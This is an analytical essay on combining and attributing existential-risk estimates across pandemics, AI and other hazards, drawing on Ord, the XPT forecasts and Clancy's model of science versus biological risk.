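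If Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics is set to zero and the rest are kept, the total is 15%, or about 1 in 7. Setting natural pandemics to zero instead changes Ord's total by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, while setting AI to zero cuts it roughly in half, to 9%.

Setting the risk from engineered pandemics to zero lowers the total by 2.8 percentage points, not the full 3.3, because in some futures another hazard would have caused an existential catastrophe anyway. In their paper on a counterintuitive effect of combining risks, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths accept that this overlap makes very little difference when all the risks are close to zero. It matters a great deal when risks are large. If AI had a 90% chance of ending humanity and engineered pandemics were the only other danger, eliminating them would lower the total by only a third of a percentage point.

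Ord's uncertainty about AI affects the total much more than deleting pandemics does. If the AI estimate is three times too low, the total is 36%, and if it is three times too high, the total is 12%. In a passage quoted in *Critical Review of The Precipice*, Ord says that the total is very sensitive to the top few risks, which are also among the least well understood. Setting the two pandemic rows to zero barely changes the total, although they make up about 18% of the column's sum. A reader who saw only the total therefore could not tell whether it included 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics or nothing.

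### Correlated hazards

The formula assumes that hazards are independent, but real hazards probably share some causes. Whatever the correlation, the total from Ord's entries must be between 10% and 19%. It would be 10%, the entry for AI and the largest, if the other catastrophes could happen only in futures where AI would have caused one too. It would be 19%, the sum of the entries, if no two of the catastrophes could happen in the same future.

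Positive correlation seems more likely, since hostile or badly run governments would make several hazards worse at once. Suppose there is a 50% chance that all of Ord's risks are twice as high as in the table, and a 50% chance that they are all zero. The average for each hazard is unchanged, but the total falls from 17.8% to 16.8%, very close to Ord's 1 in 6. Setting the risk from engineered pandemics to zero then lowers the total by only 2.4 percentage points. Ord may not have reasoned this way, since rounding explains his total equally well. But the example suggests that even strong correlation affects the total less than the uncertainty about AI does.

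Correlation can also come from not knowing which forecasters to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that predictions in the XPT were highly correlated across topics. People who gave AI a higher risk also tended to give higher risks to pathogens and nuclear weapons. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did little to narrow the disagreement between specialists and superforecasters. A reader who thinks either the pessimists or the optimists might be right is in much the same position as someone who doesn't know whether the century will be careless or careful, because if the pessimists are right about one hazard, they are more likely to be right about the others.

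Hazards can also combine. The reference entry *Compound existential risk* gives the example of climate change that raises international tension and sets off a race to build AI. Such interactions make the figure for a single hazard hard to interpret. Ord gives climate change a 0.1% existential risk, but he also guessed in an interview that total risk over a century would be between 0.1 and 1 percentage points lower without climate change. (Aird notes that the wording is ambiguous and that this is the reading that makes sense.) Much of the danger that climate change creates may therefore be counted in the rows for war and AI.

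The same goes for pandemics as a risk factor. If an AI system ends humanity partly because an earlier pandemic made governments more hostile, the loss belongs in the AI row. Adding a separate row for this indirect effect would count some catastrophes twice, since the AI estimate should already include them.

### When one catastrophe comes first

Humanity can go extinct only once, so if AI kills everyone in 2050, no pathogen can do so in 2080. "The existential risk from pandemics" could therefore mean either the chance that a pandemic would ruin humanity's future if nothing else did so first, or the chance that a pandemic will be what ruins it.

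The formula for independent risks uses the probability that each hazard would cause a catastrophe if no other hazard caused one first. Probabilities that each hazard is the actual cause can be added, because only one hazard can come first. The choice makes little difference for Ord's table. If his 3.3% for engineered pandemics is the first kind of probability and all the risks are spread evenly over the century, the probability that an engineered pandemic is the actual cause is about 3.1%.

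Whether the figure for one hazard assumes that humanity survives the others makes a large difference to someone who expects AI to destroy humanity soon. Suppose a person gives AI a 90% chance of doing so by 2050, and thinks that engineered pathogens would have a 3.3% chance of destroying civilisation by 2100 if it survives AI. The chance that a pathogen is the actual cause is then 10% of 3.3%, or 0.33%, which rounds to zero to the nearest percent. This person may be just as worried about pathogens as Ord is, but thinks AI will probably destroy humanity first.

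### Why medians do not add up

Ord's table gives one person's beliefs, but the XPT combined those of many people, which creates a further problem. The organisers asked separately about extinction and catastrophe from any cause, so Hadshar could compare the superforecasters' totals with their medians for each hazard.

| Cause, by 2100 | At least 10% of humanity dead | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
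| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
| Pathogens, natural and engineered | 1.8% | 0.012% |
| Other natural causes | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
| Sum of the rows above | 7.98% | 0.47% |
| Any cause | 9.05% | 1% |

The figures for separate hazards add up to 88% of the total for catastrophe but only 47% of the total for extinction. The pathogen figures come from a separate survey, but this cannot explain much of the gap for extinction, because pathogens would need an extinction risk about 45 times as high to fill it. Some of the missing risk may come from causes that the organisers did not ask about, and some may be an effect of using medians, as an invented example with three forecasters shows.

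| | AI | Nuclear war | Pandemics | Any cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 3% | 0 | 0 | 3% |
| Second forecaster | 0 | 3% | 0 | 3% |
| Third forecaster | 0 | 0 | 3% | 3% |
| Median | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3% |

Each forecaster is consistent, and all of them agree on the total, but the median for every hazard is zero. A published table of these medians would show no risk from pandemics, although a third of the group thinks pandemics are the only risk. Medians can also add up to more than the total. If each forecaster had instead given 3% to two of the three hazards, the medians would add up to 9%, while everyone's total would be about 6%.

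Medians add up if the forecasters rank in the same order on every hazard, because the same person is then in the middle each time. The high correlation in the XPT should therefore make the problem milder than in the example. Grilo's statistics, which cover all the participants and not only the superforecasters, allow a rough check. They give annual extinction risks and exclude forecasts of exactly zero. The sums and shares are calculated from these statistics.

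| Type of average | AI | Nuclear war | Natural causes other than pathogens | Sum | Any cause | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.0129% | 0.0013% | 0.0001% | 0.0142% | 0.0287% | 50% |
| Geometric mean | 0.0055% | 0.0009% | 0.00005% | 0.0065% | 0.0136% | 48% |
| Ordinary mean | 0.120% | 0.021% | 0.008% | 0.149% | 0.165% | 90% |

Ordinary means add up if the same people answer every question and the categories don't overlap. Here they leave only a tenth of the total unexplained, compared with about half for the other two averages. So most of the gap in the medians probably comes from the type of average rather than from a large unnamed hazard. The unexplained tenth is about 0.016% a year, or 1.2% by 2100, and covers pathogens and everything else missing from the table. But the 1.2% is unreliable, because a few very high forecasts dominate these means and slightly different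 numbers of people answered each question.

The 2008 Oxford survey shows a similar pattern. Its median estimate for extinction from any cause by 2100 is 19% in Aird's database, while the medians for seven of the eight named hazards add up to 13.6%. Including the eighth, all wars, would close part of the gap, but it overlaps with nuclear war, which is already counted.

When forecasters estimate the total in a separate question, a zero for pandemics does not change it. The superforecasters' total would still be 1% if both their pathogen medians had been zero, and the part not accounted for by the separate hazards would be slightly larger.

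### Risks that nobody listed

Most tables need a row for dangers that do not fit elsewhere. In Ord's table, unforeseen risks from human activity have the same 1 in 30 chance as engineered pandemics. A mixed group that includes permanent dystopia, nanotechnology and hostile aliens has a 1 in 50 chance. Together these two rows make up 28% of the column's sum. Aird was surprised at how high these two estimates were, but had no strong view on whether they should be lower.

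The forecasting group Samotsvety made a similar judgement about smaller disasters. Seven of its members estimated the chance that various hazards would directly kill more than a million people in any one year of the next ten. "The unexpected", meaning anything not on the group's list, came third at 21%, just behind war at 23% and natural pandemics at 22%. They gave AI 10% and biological weapons 2.2%. One forecaster found it funny that the unexpected had scored so high after the group had tried to list everything that could plausibly go wrong. Only four people gave an estimate for the unexpected, ranging from 15% to 30%. One suggested checking how many past catastrophes would have come as a surprise, to give the number a firmer basis.

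A residual row can contain biological risk. Someone who filled in Ord's table without having heard of mirror bacteria could have allowed for them only under unforeseen risks. Today the same person would probably put them under engineered pandemics, and should lower the unforeseen row to match. Ord's mixed group also includes microbes that a spacecraft might bring back from another planet, so the risk of a plague caused by them would not be in either pandemic row. An analyst who gives pandemics a zero may therefore still have counted some risk from disease in a residual row.

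People are also bad at judging how much to put in such a row. In *Fault Trees* (1978), the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start and asked what share of failures each reason caused. People who saw the full diagram put about 8% under "all other problems". Others saw a version without three of the branches, to which the first group had attributed 39% of failures. This second group should have put about 47% under other problems, but put only 14%. Experienced mechanics also raised the share by far too little.

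Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained results like these in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people judge the probability of a hypothesis A, as against an alternative B, by

P(A, B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

where s is the support for each hypothesis, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. Support depends on the description as well as the facts. If A has two parts, A₁ and A₂, then

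s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

because naming the parts brings to mind evidence that the general description does not. When Tversky and Koehler asked Stanford students what share of deaths in the United States had natural causes, the average answer was 58%. Students who judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately gave answers that added up to 73%.

Going by these experiments, a table with one row for pandemics and six for different kinds of AI disaster will probably make AI look more dangerous relative to pandemics than a table with one row for each hazard. And if an analyst drops the pandemic row because it rounds to zero, people who later fill in the table are unlikely to put enough of the missing risk under "other".

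It is unclear how strongly this bias affects practised forecasters, who might know about it and correct for it. In the XPT, the named causes added up to less than the total, the reverse of the students' result. The form of the question may matter even more than the number of rows. According to a reader's comment on the tournament announcement, members of the public who answered in odds gave extinction risks about a million times lower than those who answered in percentages. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute replied, in a personal capacity, that the effect was probably weaker among tournament participants. Nobody seems to have measured it in that group, so it is risky to combine a pandemic row from a survey that used odds with an AI row from one that used percentages.

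### Where to count a pathogen made with AI

Suppose a small group uses an AI model to design a virus, releases it, and kills nearly everyone. An analyst could reasonably count this as an AI catastrophe, a bioweapon attack or a pandemic. Estimates in current use differ in which category they apply, and some do not specify one.

For example, Aird distinguishes several things that Ord's row for "unaligned" AI might cover, including AI that pursues its own goals, AI that makes catastrophic mistakes, and AI that obeys a malicious user. Ord concentrates on AI that seizes control, but also mentions the deliberate misuse of very powerful systems. Aird could not tell whether Ord's 1 in 10 estimate includes misuse. If it does, an AI-designed plague might belong in either the AI row or the pandemic row.

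The XPT has a similar ambiguity. Hadshar quotes a team's summary of its discussion of AI catastrophe, according to which many forecasters cited a "super pathogen" that an AI might develop or release, by accident or on purpose. Some of the tournament's AI risk is therefore a risk of dying from disease. The separate survey included a question about genetically engineered pathogens, so people could have counted the same event there too. We can't tell from the medians how many people counted it once, twice or not at all.

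Researchers writing in Scientific American counted engineered pathogens as part of the risk from AI. They asked whether AI could cause human extinction and considered nuclear war and pandemics as possible means. They concluded that a nuclear war started by AI would probably leave survivors. But they thought someone could probably design a combination of pathogens with nearly 100% lethality, and that AI could spread them quickly around the world. If pathogens are counted this way, believing that engineered disease could kill everyone raises the estimate for AI.

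The next table shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose an analyst gives a 5% chance to an existential catastrophe caused by AI without disease, 1% to one caused by a pathogen made with AI, and 0.04% to one caused by any other pathogen. To keep the arithmetic simple, each catastrophe is counted only under its actual cause, so the chances can be added.

| Where the AI-made pathogen goes | AI | Pandemics | Sum of the rows |
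|---|---|---|---|
| Under AI | 6% | 0.04% | 6.04% |
| Under pandemics | 5% | 1.04% | 6.04% |
| Under both | 6% | 1.04% | 7.04% |
| In a row of its own (1%) | 5% | 0.04% | 6.04% |

In whole percentages, the first and last methods give pandemics zero, and the second gives them 1%. The analyst's beliefs are the same in every case, and the true total is always 6.04%. The third method overstates the total by a percentage point because it counts the same catastrophes twice.

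The figure for a hazard can also shrink over time without anyone deliberately reclassifying the risk. If AI tools become routine in biology laboratories, almost every engineered pathogen will be "made with AI" in some sense, even if the AI only helped someone search the literature. An analyst who counts every such pathogen under AI will report a falling pandemic risk, even if engineered pathogens are becoming more dangerous. The Lancet Commission, which counts AI-made bioweapons under malicious AI, will face this problem if it repeats its assessment in ten years.

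### How much of the risk does AI add?

An alternative is to count under AI only the risk that it adds, which requires an estimate of the risk without it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises the closest thing available, a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. They estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, including epidemics caused by laboratory accidents as well as attacks. They then estimated how that chance would change if language models (AI systems such as ChatGPT) reached certain levels of ability.

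The median expert put the risk at 0.3% for the year, or 1.5% if AI matched the best team of experts on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. The generalist forecasters gave similar answers. Most participants did not expect AI to pass that test until after 2030. However, working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, the Institute found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched a group of top virologists by April 2025.

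With these figures, the risk assigned to pandemics depends on the method of counting. If the category covers all epidemics, whatever their origin, the pandemic risk is 1.5%. If the increase is counted under AI, pandemics account for 0.3% and AI for 1.2%, or four-fifths of the risk. If every epidemic in which AI played any part is counted under AI, the figure for pandemics could be much lower than 0.3%.

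The 1.2 percentage points are only a rough measure of what AI adds. The 0.3% already included some chance that AI would become this capable, so it is not an estimate for a world without AI. If the experts had learned that AI would pass the virology test early, they might also have concluded that AI was improving quickly in general, with effects unrelated to virology.

A later experiment gave some reason to lower the figure. The nonprofit Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without language models on laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Everyone could use the internet. After eight weeks, 5.2% of those with language models had completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. The difference was not statistically significant. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports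 that 77 superforecasters and specialists had predicted medians of 27% with language models and 12% without.

Of the 65 people who answered a second survey after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, nine raised it and 30 did not change it. This survey also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said they would raise their estimates to a median of 0.7% if a future trial found that language models made novices five times as likely to succeed.

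AI did very well on a written test of virology but gave novices no measurable help in the laboratory. The trial used models from the summer of 2025, and much more capable ones have appeared since. It also tested only beginners, so it is weak evidence of how much AI helps a trained virologist. An analyst dividing the risk between AI and pandemics has to choose between a share of four-fifths, which comes from answers to a hypothetical question, and a trial result that may be out of date.

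Dividing credit among safeguards raises the same difficulty as assigning blame. The 2025 survey asked about a world in which AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. The median expert put the annual risk in that world at 1.25%. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies prevented users from bypassing their models' safeguards and the law required makers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. The first measure is an AI policy and the second a biosecurity policy. If each field were credited with the whole reduction of 0.85 percentage points, the credited reductions would add up to 1.7 points, which is more than the original risk.

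None of these percentages is an estimate of existential risk, since 100,000 people are one 80,000th of humanity. The existential risk would divide between the two categories in the same proportions as the epidemics if an epidemic were equally likely to become existential with or without help from AI. It probably isn't, because an AI capable enough to help people make influenza might later help them make something much worse. That would put an even larger share of the existential risk under AI.

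### Counting each catastrophe once

The simplest way to prevent double counting is to write the exclusions into the question. The XPT's question about extinction from natural causes excluded natural pathogens, so a forecaster could not count a plague both there and in the pathogen survey. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues classify a chain of disasters by the one that began it, which also prevents double counting when one disaster leads to another. Their rule would not settle the case of the AI-designed virus, because the human decision to attack came before the AI's design, and people disagree about which of them "began" the catastrophe.

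Samotsvety took the opposite approach and counted an event in every category that it fits. An AI-invented biological weapon used in a third world war would count under AI, biological weapons and world war. This avoids arguments about the main cause, and each row gives the probability of a disaster that involves that hazard. But the rows cannot be added to get a total, because some events would be counted more than once. Adding them gives about 86%, even without the separate row for a third world war, which is also counted as a war. The chance of at least one such disaster would be 61% if the risks were independent, and could be as low as 23% if the categories overlapped as much as possible.

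To get a total from overlapping categories, an analyst has to estimate the overlap and subtract it:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

In the invented example, 6% for AI plus 1.04% for pandemics minus 1% for AI-made pathogens gives 6.04%. With three categories, the analyst has to subtract the overlap between each pair and add back the part that all three share. Few published tables give overlaps. The Lancet Commission, whose threats also overlap, warned that readers could not add its burdens together.

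Definitions don't help when the facts are in doubt. Investigators may never find out, for example, whether a pathogen escaped from a laboratory. The XPT's organisers handled such cases by counting fractions of events. As Williams explains, if a panel of experts gave an outbreak a 30% chance of having come from a laboratory, it would count as 0.3 of a laboratory escape. The remaining 0.7 could go to other origins, so the outbreak would still count once in the total. An analyst could treat a pathogen of uncertain design in the same way, counting 0.3 of the event under AI if there were a 30% chance that AI had designed it. Counting fractions works only for uncertainty about what happened. When everyone agrees that an AI designed the virus and a person released it, how to divide the event between hazards is a matter of convention, and readers need to know the analyst's convention to interpret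 a zero.

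## How does a zero for pandemics change what gets priority?

Giving pandemics zero existential risk lowers their priority by an amount that depends on the goal. If the goal is only to protect humanity's long-term future, pandemics lose almost all their priority, and the one reason left to prevent them is that they might make some other catastrophe more likely. If the goal is to prevent as many deaths as possible among people living at the time, the zero removes only the deaths in the very worst pandemics. Those may be a small part of the expected toll or most of it, depending on whose forecasts we use.

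### Expected deaths and extinction risk

Suppose the world's population stays at 8 billion and every catastrophe short of extinction kills exactly 10% of people, the smallest toll that counts in the XPT. If C is the probability of a catastrophe and E the probability of extinction, expected deaths by 2100 are

D = (C − E) × 0.8 billion + E × 8 billion

For engineered pathogens, the superforecasters' median estimates are 0.8% for catastrophe and 0.01% for extinction. These give 6.3 million expected deaths from catastrophes with survivors and 0.8 million from extinction. The table shows the same calculation for other medians that Hadshar and Williams report.

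| Forecasters | Hazard | Expected deaths, catastrophes with survivors | Expected deaths, extinction | Extinction's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | Natural pathogens | 8.0 million | 0.1 million | 2% |
| Superforecasters | Engineered pathogens | 6.3 million | 0.8 million | 11% |
| Superforecasters | Nuclear weapons | 31 million | 6 million | 16% |
| Superforecasters | AI | 14 million | 30 million | 68% |
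| Biorisk experts | Natural pathogens | 6.7 million | 0.8 million | 11% |
| Biorisk experts | Engineered pathogens | 16 million | 80 million | 83% |
| AI experts | AI | 72 million | 240 million | 77% |

Extinction accounts for five-sixths of the expected deaths from engineered pathogens in the biorisk experts' estimates, so setting its probability to zero can matter a great deal even to someone who gives future generations no weight.

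How much the zero changes priorities also depends on the reason for it. One analyst might accept a 1% chance of an engineered pandemic but assign it zero extinction risk because they expect isolated groups to survive. If the pandemic would kill 95% of people, expected deaths fall only from 80 million to 76 million. Another analyst might assign zero because they think no engineered pathogen could kill more than a tenth of humanity, which would reduce expected deaths to 8 million at most.

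The superforecasters' figures imply about 44 million expected deaths from AI and 15 million from all pathogens, a ratio of about 3 to 1. For extinction risk the ratio is about 32 to 1. Someone who relies on these forecasts therefore has to decide which goal matters more before deciding how much attention pathogens deserve. With the specialists' forecasts the choice hardly matters, because AI leads by about 3 to 1 on both measures. (That comparison sets the AI experts' answers against those of a different group, the biorisk experts.)

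The assumption that catastrophes kill only 10% of people makes extinction look more important than it probably is. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2024) assumes that engineered pandemics in this range kill 20% on average. If all the catastrophes in the table killed 20%, extinction's share of the deaths from engineered pathogens would fall to 6% for the superforecasters and 71% for the biorisk experts, and AI's lead in expected deaths would shrink to 2 to 1. The paper also gives the expert median for catastrophe as 4% instead of 3%, which would lower extinction's share for the experts from 83% to 77% under the 10% assumption. The calculation also combines medians that may come from different people.

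A larger problem is that the table leaves out every pandemic that kills fewer than one person in ten. Madhav and colleagues' simulations imply about 188 million deaths from respiratory pandemics over 75 years, more than four times the superforecasters' figure for AI. AI might cause smaller disasters too, and nobody has simulated those in the same way. But someone who wants to prevent deaths and believes the simulations has a good case for putting pandemics first, whatever their existential risk.

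### What the money would achieve

Where money should go depends on how easily each risk can be reduced, as well as on its size. Suppose that $1 billion could remove either 1% of the risk from AI or 5% of the risk from pathogens. On the superforecasters' figures, spending it on pathogens would prevent about 760,000 expected deaths, compared with 440,000 for AI, but spending it on AI would reduce extinction risk by more than six times as much.

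To prevent as many expected deaths as the same money spent on AI, spending on pathogens would have to remove about three times as large a share of the risk. To reduce extinction risk by as much, it would have to remove a share 32 times as large. That multiple is large but not absurd for a problem that Snyder-Beattie considers unusually easy to reduce. If the extinction risk from pathogens is exactly zero, no multiple is large enough, so the analyst has no reason to ask what the measures would cost.

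The XPT participants did not divide money by extinction risk alone. Hadshar reports that the organisers asked how they would allocate an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, and $50 billion in a world not yet spending anything on these risks. Superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share on every question, with one exception. After the tournament, the superforecasters gave the largest share of the $50 billion to nuclear risk, although they thought AI was five times as likely to cause extinction. Hadshar suggests that they saw AI as underfunded at the margin but thought nuclear risk deserved more money overall.

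### Is faster science worth its biological risks?

Sometimes a choice would help with one goal and harm the other. Scientific research makes people richer and healthier, but it may also help someone engineer a deadly virus sooner. Clancy compares the expected course of history with one in which science stops for a year. People would lose a year of scientific progress, but the pause would also delay by a year what he calls the "time of perils", when new biotechnology makes engineered pandemics more frequent and deadly.

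He introduces the model with a parent whose child will be born just as the time of perils begins. Let U be the value of a lifetime and d the extra chance each year of dying in an engineered pandemic. An additional year of danger puts both the child's life and the future grandchild's at risk, so it costs 2dU. Research takes decades to pay off, so only the grandchild benefits, by a proportion x from higher income and y from a longer life. The year of science is worth having if

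2dU < (x + y)U

Clancy estimates that a year of science raises all later incomes by 0.25%, which makes a life about 0.125% better. Global life expectancy had been rising by about four months a year, and he credits science with 56% of that, so y is about 0.26%. The two sides are then equal when d is about 0.2% a year.

The full model follows the world's population. It assumes that discoveries take about 20 years to become technology in rich countries and another 54 to reach the average person. It also assumes a 2% chance each year that AI, war or some other upheaval changes the world so much that past trends are no longer a guide. The break-even value of d falls to 0.1545%, or 0.1315% in a more realistic version in which health gains gradually slow. Added mortality of about 0.15% a year is equivalent to a pandemic that kills half of humanity once every 320 years.

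Clancy then uses the XPT forecasts to estimate the actual danger. Where the table gives a range, each end comes from one of the model's two versions.

| | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
|---|---|---|
| Added mortality per year | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| Share of science's benefits that it cancels | 1–2% | 28–30% |
| Extinction risk per year | 0.00016% | 0.023% |
| Value of the long-run future at which a pause becomes better | 19,000–91,000 years of today's world | 95–470 years of today's world |

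The experts' estimate of added mortality is about 20 times the superforecasters' but still less than a third of the break-even level. If pandemics cannot end civilisation, the benefits of science clearly outweigh its biological risks on either group's figures. The mortality estimates include people who would die in an extinction-level pandemic, but at this stage the model includes no effect of such a pandemic on humanity's later prospects.

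The verdict becomes much less secure once extinction can destroy those prospects. The experts' estimate of extinction risk is about 140 times the superforecasters'. Clancy measures the value of the future in years of today's world, meaning the well-being of everyone now alive for one year. His formula for the break-even is approximately

V = B / dₓ

Pausing science becomes as good as continuing it when the value of the long-run future is V = B/dₓ, where B is the net benefit of a year of science and dₓ is the yearly extinction risk. In the more realistic version of the model, the superforecasters' figures give a B of about 0.03 years of today's world and a dₓ of 0.0000016, so V is about 19,000 years. The experts' figures give a B of about 0.022 and a dₓ of 0.00023, so V is about 95 years.

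Many people would say humanity's future is worth more than 95 years like the present one, but fewer would be confident that it is worth 19,000. Clancy cites the economist Tyler Cowen, who once said he expects a population of around 10 billion to last for centuries but not for 50,000 years. On that view, the experts' forecasts would make extinction a serious objection to faster science, but the superforecasters' might not.

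Discount rates give a similar answer. If the population stays constant and incomes grow by 1% a year, valuing the future at 95 years of today's world is equivalent to using a discount rate of about 1.4% a year, and valuing it at 19,000 years is equivalent to using about 0.05%. US government guidance from 2023 recommended rates as low as 1.1% for the very long run, and an Open Philanthropy report used 0.2%. Both fall between those two rates, so a pause would be better if the experts are right, and continued research would be better if the superforecasters are.

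Someone who takes very unlikely outcomes seriously might favour a pause in both cases. Clancy points out that a one-in-a-trillion chance of settling the galaxy could be worth at least a million years of today's world.

If dₓ is exactly zero, V is infinite, and no future is valuable enough to justify a pause on these grounds. But if dₓ merely rounds to zero, at one in 10 million a year for example, V would be about 300,000 years of today's world, still below the million in the galaxy example. The difference between zero and a tiny number can therefore reverse the model's conclusion for anyone who values the far future that highly.

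### Clancy's own conclusion

Clancy thinks there is about a 75% chance that the superforecasters are right. One of his reasons is that participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower extinction risks. Among superforecasters, the best fifth at this task put the risk of extinction from any cause at 0.4%, and the worst fifth put it at 7%. However, Hadshar notes that superforecasters scored higher than experts only because they were better at predicting the forecasts of other superforecasters, a fairly small community whose members often discuss forecasts with one another. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts' forecasts.

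His other reasons concern pessimism and past accuracy. The third of participants most worried about AI gave a 0.14% chance to catastrophes such as asteroid strikes and supervolcanoes, while the least worried third gave 0.01%. Since these hazards don't depend on AI, the gap suggests that some people are pessimistic in general, and Clancy suspects that such people are more likely to become experts on catastrophe. He also cites a 2014 report in which futurists and biosecurity experts estimated the chances of biological attacks by various groups from 2013 to 2022. The midpoints of their estimates add up to 2.75 attacks and the lower ends to 1.23, while apparently one attack occurred.

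One attack is very little evidence, and more evidence has come in since. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters and experts did about equally well on the questions that had resolved by mid-2025. That makes 75% look a little high, though it doesn't show that the experts are right about extinction.

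Even if the experts are right about the danger, a pause might not help. Clancy sees a 50% chance that the crucial discoveries have already been made, in which case slowing science would delay nothing. He also sees a 50% chance that faster science would reduce the overall risk by producing defences sooner. Researchers do respond quickly to biological crises, and after May 2020 about 5% of new academic papers concerned COVID-19. Clancy multiplies 25% by 50% and 50% again to get about a 6% chance that faster science is not worth the extinction risk.

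Clancy acknowledges that a 6% chance of being wrong could still decide the matter if the loss were large enough. He declines to combine his probabilities with a value for the future because he distrusts models so far from historical experience. In a rough version of that calculation, a 6.25% chance of the experts' extinction risk is equivalent to about 0.0014% a year. Dividing 0.03 by that gives a break-even value for the future of about 2,000 years of today's world, which is not far above the value that a 0.2% discount rate implies. This leaves out the possibility that faster science lowers the risk, which might shift the result back in its favour.

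The model's result also depends on how soon the world changes. With a 2% yearly chance of upheaval, there is a 22% chance that past trends still hold after 74 years, when the benefits of today's research arrive. If the yearly chance is 5%, because AI is likely to transform the world soon, that chance falls to 2%. In the model, the time of perils begins after about 15 years, so a shorter horizon removes more of the benefits than of the dangers. The break-even is therefore well below 0.15% for readers who expect transformative AI soon.

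Clancy recommends pursuing faster science and lower biological risk separately, with more weight on faster science. This is sensible if policymakers can reduce the danger without slowing research in general. Many defences against pandemics do not require anyone to keep useful and harmful technologies apart. Clancy quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who doubted in 1955 that this was possible, writing that "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs".

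### Measures that serve both goals

Masks, clean air and early detection help against a wide range of pathogens. In *Envisioning a world immune to global catastrophic biological risks* (2020), Carl Shulman argues that genetic sequencing, physical barriers, sterilisation and robotics could eventually contain any new pandemic, natural or deliberate. These measures do not require knowing the pathogen in advance, and they are of little use to anyone trying to build a weapon.

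A good reusable respirator lets through about 1% of the particles in the air. If it filters exhaled air equally well and everyone wears one, only about 0.01% of the particles from an infected person would reach someone else. That would stop a COVID-like virus and probably a far deadlier one, as long as people wore the respirators properly and had somewhere safe to eat and sleep.

Early detection matters most for diseases that spread before they make people ill. If infections double every three days, a disease detected when it has reached 0.1% of the population needs about ten more doublings to reach everyone, which would give governments roughly a month to act. Monitoring for such diseases would also give earlier warning of an ordinary influenza pandemic, and cleaner indoor air would reduce colds and flu every winter, even without a pandemic.

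A government that gave pandemics zero existential risk would still have good reasons to pay for all of these, but it might choose different versions. To limit deaths in a pandemic like COVID-19, it could reasonably spend more on vaccines for the virus families most likely to cause natural outbreaks. Shulman and Thornley list such vaccines among the US government's proposals for 2023 in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* Because an attacker could choose a pathogen outside those families, a government worried about extinction would spend more on protection that works against any pathogen, and would give it first to the people who run power stations and water supplies.

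| Measure | Pandemic like COVID-19 | Engineered pandemic that kills billions | Survival of the last few groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines for known virus families | Large benefit | Depends on the pathogen | Small benefit |
| Respirators, clean air, early detection | Large benefit | Large benefit | Some benefit |
| Limits on creating mirror bacteria | None | Prevents one possible cause | Prevents one possible cause |
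| Refuges | Almost none | Almost none | Large benefit |

(The entries are rough judgements, not measurements.)

Refuges show the difference between the goals most clearly. Suppose a $100 million refuge was certain to keep 1,000 people alive through an extinction-level pandemic. If the chance of such a pandemic is 1%, the refuge saves ten lives in expectation, at $10 million each. If the chance is 0.01%, it saves a tenth of a life, at $1 billion per life. A health ministry would have much better uses for the money. But those 1,000 people might allow humanity to recover instead of going extinct, so someone concerned with the long-term future could consider the refuge a bargain.

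If pandemics pose no existential risk, refuges lose their value as a defence against disease. They might still be worth building for other disasters, such as nuclear war, so a planner should not cancel them based on the pandemic estimate alone.

Limits on mirror bacteria are a less clear case. They would do nothing about influenza or coronaviruses, but they could prevent more than extinction, because a release could also kill billions of people without ending humanity. In the invented example earlier, the chance of a catastrophic release this century was 0.1%. Even if every such catastrophe left survivors and killed only a tenth of humanity, that would mean 800,000 expected deaths. A ban would sacrifice little except the benefits of research that has not begun.

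### Counting only the people alive now

Shulman has long argued that spending much more on preventing catastrophes is justified even if we don't value the far future. He and the philosopher Elliott Thornley make this case using the cost-benefit analysis that governments already apply to road safety and pollution.

They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, about six times the XPT's threshold. For the next century they use Ord's estimates of 10% for AI and 3% for engineered pandemics, together with his 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. If the risks are independent, the total is

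1 − 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95 ≈ 17%

That is about 1.85% per decade. Since the world's population will probably stay below 9 billion until 2035, at least five people in nine would die in such a catastrophe, which makes each person's risk about 1.03%. After allowing for people who will die of other causes first, Shulman and Thornley conclude that the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one of these catastrophes in the next decade. This is about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

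The figure depends heavily on Ord's estimates, but the argument holds with much lower ones. The superforecasters' medians for AI, nuclear weapons and pathogens imply about 97 million expected deaths by 2100, or roughly a 0.15% risk per person per decade. That is about one and a half times the risk from cars, even though it counts every catastrophe with survivors at its minimum death toll. The risk from pathogens alone is only about 0.024% per decade, or one in 4,000.

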